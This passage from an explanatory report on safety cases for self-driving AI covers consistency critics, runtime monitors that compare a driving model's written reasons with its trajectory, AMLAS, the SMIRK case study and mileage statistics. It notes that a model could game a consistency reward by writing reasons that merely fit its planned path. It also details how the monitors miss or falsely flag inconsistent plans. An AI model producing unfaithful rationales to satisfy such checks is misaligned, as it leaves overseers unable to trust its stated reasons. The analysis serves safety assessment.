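They then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to check five relations: whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification fits the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and whether the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when two of these parts fit and 0 when they do not, the whole output is consistent when

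$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} R(u,v) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of five pairs. A single mismatch makes the product zero. During reinforcement learning, a driving model earned rewards both for staying close to the human driver's path and for output that the critic considered consistent.

On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of this model's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its trajectory. This model's average trajectory error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. A simpler reward, in which a language model compared the reasoning with an expert's, reached 57.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new critic. Google's Gemini labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's labelling criteria, although its labels matched those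 of most human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases.

One test used an image generator to put a fire, a fallen cyclist or an oncoming vehicle into 66 scenes. The specially trained model recognised the hazard and changed its trajectory because of it in five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in three (4.6%). The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. Each model failed to respond properly in more than 90% of the scenes.

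Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks, but they acknowledge that a model that passes is not necessarily faithful. A model could earn the same reward by learning to write whatever reasons fit the trajectory it is about to produce. To find out whether the training made the model's reasons faithful, researchers would have to edit those reasons and measure whether the trajectory changes accordingly, as Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues did for other models. Foutter and colleagues do not report such a test.

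### Checking text against trajectory at run time

A monitor can check whether a driving model's text and trajectory agree without anyone knowing how the model works. Yu and colleagues propose treating the sentence the model writes as a specification for its trajectory. If the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" and the trajectory only slows down, the monitor raises an alarm before the car has carried out the plan.

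Comparing a model's driving with the reason it writes is useful only if the reason is reliable, so people first assessed 150 sentences that Alpamayo-1.5 had written in a simulator built from real drives. A third were unreliable. Most of these cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane, and seven prescribed an unsafe manoeuvre. The sentences were most reliable on routine matters such as following another car, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were reliable.

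The trajectory matched 74 of the 100 reliable sentences. This is more encouraging than the result for left and right, which was close to chance. But the judges could see the road, and they assessed every kind of manoeuvre, including the many in which the car just kept to its lane. The figure also excludes the unreliable sentences.

The monitors used language models as judges. When the judges received only the car's future positions and speeds, they often mistook a bend for a lane change. Adding the car's distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map, helped all four judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 inconsistent trajectories with the map information and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones. Without it, the same judge caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15. A much smaller model that could run locally caught 23 with the map information, but wrongly flagged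 16.

Disagreement between the text and the trajectory was a useful warning of danger. Seven of the 26 inconsistent trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Alpamayo makes ten plans a second, so if that rate held on the road, a car that braked at every alarm would brake constantly. The rate may be lower in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose scenes for variety. An alarm also doesn't show whether the text or the trajectory is wrong. If the text is wrong and the trajectory is right, making the car follow the text would create the danger.

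A monitor could instead watch for sudden changes in the text. In tests by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, the sentence changed in 65% of the cases with a large trajectory shift and in 10% of the rest. They found these changes by comparing each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car in fog does not have. They suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next but have not yet tested this. A monitor could not rely on the wording alone, because the model wrote "the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently from corrupted images as from clean ones.

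Agreement between a model's written reason and its trajectory would not prove that the reason caused the manoeuvre. The same street scene may have produced both, as seems to happen in ORION, and a monitor in the car cannot remove an object from the scene to check.

A plan can agree with its stated reason and still be unsafe. Yu and colleagues collected 15 further unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, all with reliable sentences, and five of them did what their sentences described. They also tested their monitors' accuracy only on sentences that people had already found reliable, and nobody makes that selection in a moving car. If the model overlooks the child, writes "keep lane since the road is clear" and keeps to its lane at 30 km/h, the text and the trajectory agree.

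## Where do audits and explanations fit in a safety case?

A safety case has to state what each piece of evidence supports. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car, driving at no more than 30 km/h on lit residential streets at night, is acceptably safe around children who step out from behind parked vehicles. Data audits, explanations and driving tests can all support this claim, but at different steps of the argument.

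### From the top claim to the evidence

In the running example, the car stops just short of the child if it starts to brake 0.3 seconds after she comes into view. If the planner and the brakes take 0.1 seconds of that, the detector has 0.2 seconds to find her. The manufacturer could then divide the top claim into the smaller claims in this table, which counts runs on recorded encounters as driving tests:

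| Claim | Data audit | Explanation | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the child within 0.2 seconds leaves time to stop | None | None | Measures delays and braking |
| The training data has enough correctly labelled scenes of this kind | Main evidence | None | None |
| The test scenes are new to the network and typical of these streets | Main evidence | None | None |
| The detector finds such children within 0.2 seconds | Checks the test labels | None | Main evidence |
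| The detector responds to the child, so it will also find her on untested streets | Shows which conditions varied | Main evidence | Some, if the tests vary the scene |
| The planner brakes because of her | None | Main evidence | Some, for the scenes tested |
| The whole car stops in time | None | None | Main evidence |
| Such collisions stay rare once the car is on sale | None | Helps to find causes | Main evidence, from the fleet |

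An audit of the training data gives the top claim only limited support. If the detector finds the child in time in 300 new and typical encounters, it has learned to find her, however few examples it trained on. Training on 5,000 examples does not make up for missing her. An audit of the test data matters more, because a low miss rate is weak evidence if the test streets also appear in the training set or every child is in plain view. Auditing the training data is most useful before there is a network to test, and when a test fails and the developer needs to know why.

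Explanations help a developer judge whether test results will hold on untested streets. Three hundred test encounters cannot include every combination of coat, lamp and vehicle. If the detector still finds the child after an engineer moves her out of the lamplight and replaces the van with a hedge, the developer has some reason to expect similar results elsewhere, a reason that more tests under street lamps would not provide.

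None of this evidence shows that 7.5 metres is the right distance to plan for. If the child steps out 5 metres ahead, the car has to start braking the instant she appears, and no detector is that fast. The manufacturer has to choose the distance from accident records and a hazard analysis, and may conclude that the car should pass parked vans more slowly.

### AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of such an argument that concerns a trained network. They developed it at the University of York, and it has six stages that run alongside the network's development. For the child behind the van, the developer would:

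1. decide which of the whole car's safety requirements the network has to meet, such as finding the child within 0.2 seconds
2. turn these into requirements that someone can measure on the network's output, such as a maximum miss rate
3. write requirements for the data and produce three separate datasets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification
4. train the network and try it on the developers' test data
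5. test it on the verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way
6. install the network in the car and test them together

At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a template for one part of the argument, and the parts together make up the network's safety case. The developer may have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the network misses children in dark coats, the remedy could be more data or a different requirement.

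In AMLAS, data audits belong to the third stage and driving tests to the sixth, but explanations have no stage of their own. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) remarks that safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on the network's performance and robustness. A network that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons could therefore pass, unless a robustness test happens to include a case where its shortcut fails. Developers can partly close this gap by using counterfactuals as robustness tests. Moving the child out of the lamplight checks what the detector responds to, and also tests whether it still detects the child when the light changes.

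Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the network and the computer it runs on. Someone else must decide how much risk is acceptable and assign the right requirements to the network, and the template includes this as an explicit assumption. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release. A detector fits that description better than a VLA also trained by rewarding good driving, although Hawkins and colleagues expect the guidance on requirements and data to help with systems trained with rewards too.

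### SMIRK, a complete example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system they built for this purpose. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They published the software, the images and the complete safety case, so anyone can check their work.

SMIRK uses radar to find objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. Before the car brakes, a second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the image differs too much, SMIRK does not brake. The cage is there because braking hard for a traffic cone could cause a fatal crash.

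SMIRK's ODD is a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so it excludes both the darkness and the parked van in the running example. Borg and colleagues kept the ODD this small so that they could finish the safety argument, which still needed 34 documents and other items.

The team organised the data requirements under the four properties that Ashmore and colleagues proposed (relevant, complete, balanced and accurate) and linked them to the safety requirements in a table. For example, the images had to show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and the bounding boxes could be no more than 10% larger than necessary. The team placed each of eight simulated people in 616 scenarios, 4,928 in total.

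Engineers who had not helped to develop the network then tested it on about 209,000 verification images and concluded that it met all its requirements. The team also tested the whole system in the simulator, using 25 pedestrian scenarios chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. Both runs met the test's criterion, which requires SMIRK to brake but not to avoid the pedestrian.

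### Gaps in SMIRK's evidence

Children make up 12.5% of the SMIRK dataset, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but none appear in the training scenes. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the only child figure for verification, to test the network on a pedestrian it had not been trained on. The network detected the child in 99.4% of the images within 80 metres. This is a good test of generalisation, but a reviewer who saw only the overall percentage might conclude that one training scene in eight shows a child, so an audit should report each dataset separately.

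The cage did much worse with a male construction worker. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections in the verification images from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The breakdown by pedestrian type implies that the worker accounts for more than 90% of the additional misses. The detector missed him in 54 images without the cage and in 2,600 with it, nearly 4% of the images he appears in. The cage probably treated him as an anomaly because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. An audit that listed clothing as an attribute would have revealed this gap before anyone trained the cage. SMIRK did brake for the worker in the four simulator scenarios that included him.

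The results for partly hidden pedestrians are also weak. The ODD has no vehicles, so the only partly hidden pedestrians are people cut off by the edge of the image. SMIRK missed 16% of them without the cage and 22% with it. The 7% limit on misses within 50 metres applies to all pedestrians together, and their overall miss rate was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and show that the requirements hold for them, but SMIRK missed a much larger share of partly hidden people than of children.

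The safety case also gives two different values for the same limit. In the list of requirements, the network may miss a pedestrian more than once in five consecutive images in at most 1% of such sequences, but the table of results sets the limit at 3%. With the cage, the measured rate was 2.3%, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The case includes no explanations, and Borg and colleagues say that SMIRK's networks produce none for their outputs. Explanations could have helped to fix the detector, which mistakes some cones, spheres and pyramids for people. These mistakes suggest that it has partly learned to respond to any object that stands out against an empty road. The cage stopped the car from braking for these shapes, but the detector still makes the mistakes. A developer could change a figure's outline and then its colours to find out which features cause the confusion,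 and then collect data to correct it.

### Why finding nothing proves little

If an engineer finds a scene where the detector picks up the child only when the pavement is lit, the claim that it responds to the child is false as stated. The engineer learns much less from finding no such scene, because the method may have missed one.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that 20% of detectors like this one have a serious shortcut. An explanation method reveals the shortcut in 40% of those detectors, and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. For 1,000 detectors, the results would be:

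| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious shortcut | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No serious shortcut | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Half of the detectors that raise an alarm have a shortcut, so an alarm increases the chance from 20% to 50%. That is enough to justify editing the scene to settle the question. After a clean result, the chance is

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{120}{840} \approx 14\%$$

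A manufacturer that reported "no shortcuts found" would be telling the truth, but the risk would have fallen by less than a third.

A clean result would become more valuable mainly if the method caught more shortcuts. If it caught 95% of them, a clean result would reduce the chance that a shortcut is present to 1.4%. Eliminating false alarms while still catching only 40% would reduce it to 13%. Repeating the search with other methods helps only if they fail independently. Even then, it would take clean results from eight methods with this method's current error rates to bring the chance below 1%. Real methods also tend to share weaknesses. Attribution maps, for example, share a weakness in detecting shortcuts that have no location in the image.

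A safety case that cites a clean result should therefore state how often the method finds known shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues measured something similar by training networks with deliberately planted shortcuts, though these may be easier to find than shortcuts a network picks up by itself.

### How many miles without a death?

A clean driving record is easier to interpret, because the number of miles limits how high the failure rate could be. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If $R$ is the chance of completing a mile without a death and $C$ is the required confidence, the distance is

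$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death during that time would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before release. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show a rate below the human average.

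Other estimates are higher. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) says that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to confirm a 99.9% improvement on human drivers. The paper objects that such models assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection does not apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, because the formula for a record without deaths does not assume a bell curve.

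The miles required grow quickly as the claim narrows. Suppose human drivers seriously injure a child stepping out from behind a parked vehicle at night once in 500 million miles (an invented figure). A fleet would then need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without such an injury to show that it does better. A developer can learn more about this case from a few hundred encounters staged with a dummy, provided the car responds to a dummy as it would to a child.

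### Waymo's record

The largest published record for a driverless fleet is now close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. According to its safety data page, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, per million miles:

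| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, whereas human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. Waymo publishes the underlying data and must file the crash reports with NHTSA, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

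The comparison does not establish how often the cars kill people. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. The national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used also covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance.

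The benchmark is also less demanding than the law may require. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the new United Nations rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Waymo says nobody records how many miles attentive drivers cover, so it compares its cars with such drivers in other research and in its assessments before release. It also doesn't adjust the benchmark for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

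Waymo's crash record is encouraging but indirect evidence about the child behind the van. Waymo argues that pedestrians regularly appear from behind parked cars over such distances, and that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars handled these encounters badly. This is a reasonable argument about typical encounters, but a shortcut that made the cars miss one hidden child in a thousand, on badly lit streets, might add only a crash or two to the total.

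### After a software update

Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions, and the older miles are evidence about the current version only if later updates did not make the driving worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new driving software every four weeks. Each version then drives 20 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate of about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, the expected number per version is about 0.2. If an update made serious crashes three times as common, there would be about an even chance that none happened before the next update. If it made them ten times as common, the chance of none would be about 11%.

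Waymo defends combining the miles by arguing that dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics, and it notes that studies of automatic braking combine several manufacturers' products. Combining the miles is sound for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, by testing it against acceptance criteria. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo described the crash data as "unequivocal" and also pointed to the formal safety review that precedes deployment on public roads.

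To use miles driven before an update as evidence, a developer has to argue that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. This is easier when the car has separate modules and the update affects only one of them. Retraining an end-to-end model can change every parameter, so the car may respond differently even to scenes unrelated to the reason for the update.

Audits and explanations are useful here because a developer can repeat them before the new version drives on public roads. An audit can list which kinds of scene the developer added to or removed from the training data. The developer can also run both versions on the same edited scenes, with the child present, absent or outside the lamplight, and compare their trajectories. If the new version brakes 0.2 seconds later than the old one when she is in the dark, the developer has a reason to hold back the update. The fleet's record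 would have taken months to reveal that delay, if it revealed it at all.

### How much weight should explanations carry?

Kuznietsov and colleagues make the strongest claim for explanations. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider black-box systems impossible to certify for safety at present, and regard explanation as a necessary element of trustworthy AI, though not a sufficient one. They identify five contributions it can make:

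- interpretable design, which builds a readable step into the system, as CW-Net's concept layer does
- interpretable surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the network
- interpretable monitoring, which checks the system while it runs
- auxiliary explanations, which accompany an output, as a VLA's written reasons do
- interpretable validation, which uses readable methods to test the system

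These methods deserve different weights in a safety case. A readable step or a monitor is part of the car, so a developer can test how the car drives with and without it. Surrogate models and auxiliary explanations only describe the network, so they support a claim only if someone has shown that the description is faithful. Validation is most valuable when it uncovers a fault because, as already calculated, a clean result is weak evidence.

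Borg and colleagues, citing Jia and colleagues, also call interpretability vital to any safety case, but in practice they mean that an assessor should be able to understand the evidence. They chose a simple measure of overlap between bounding boxes for this reason. SMIRK is thus a counterexample to the view that a safety case needs explanations of a network's decisions. It is a limited counterexample, because SMIRK ran only in simulation and no authority had to approve it.

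Another response to black boxes is to use models that people can read from the start. Kuznietsov and colleagues mention the view that this need not reduce performance. Such a model would remove the problem of faithfulness, because the explanation would be the calculation itself. CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner, but it made only the last step readable, and even that step probably had concept leakage. The detector that must find the child in the camera image would still be a black box.

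Waymo relies mainly on measured results, both before and after release. Its summary of the safety case lists an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics used to validate it, and the test results. The summary doesn't mention training data or explanations of individual decisions. Before its cars had driven many miles, Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

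The great advantage of this approach is that it measures harm directly, without anyone having to interpret a network. But the most convincing evidence is available only after the public has shared the road with the cars for years. A company entering the market with a newly trained VLA cannot use Waymo's 271 million miles as evidence for its own system, so it has to rely on staged tests and simulation, and on audits and edited scenes to argue that the results will hold on other streets.
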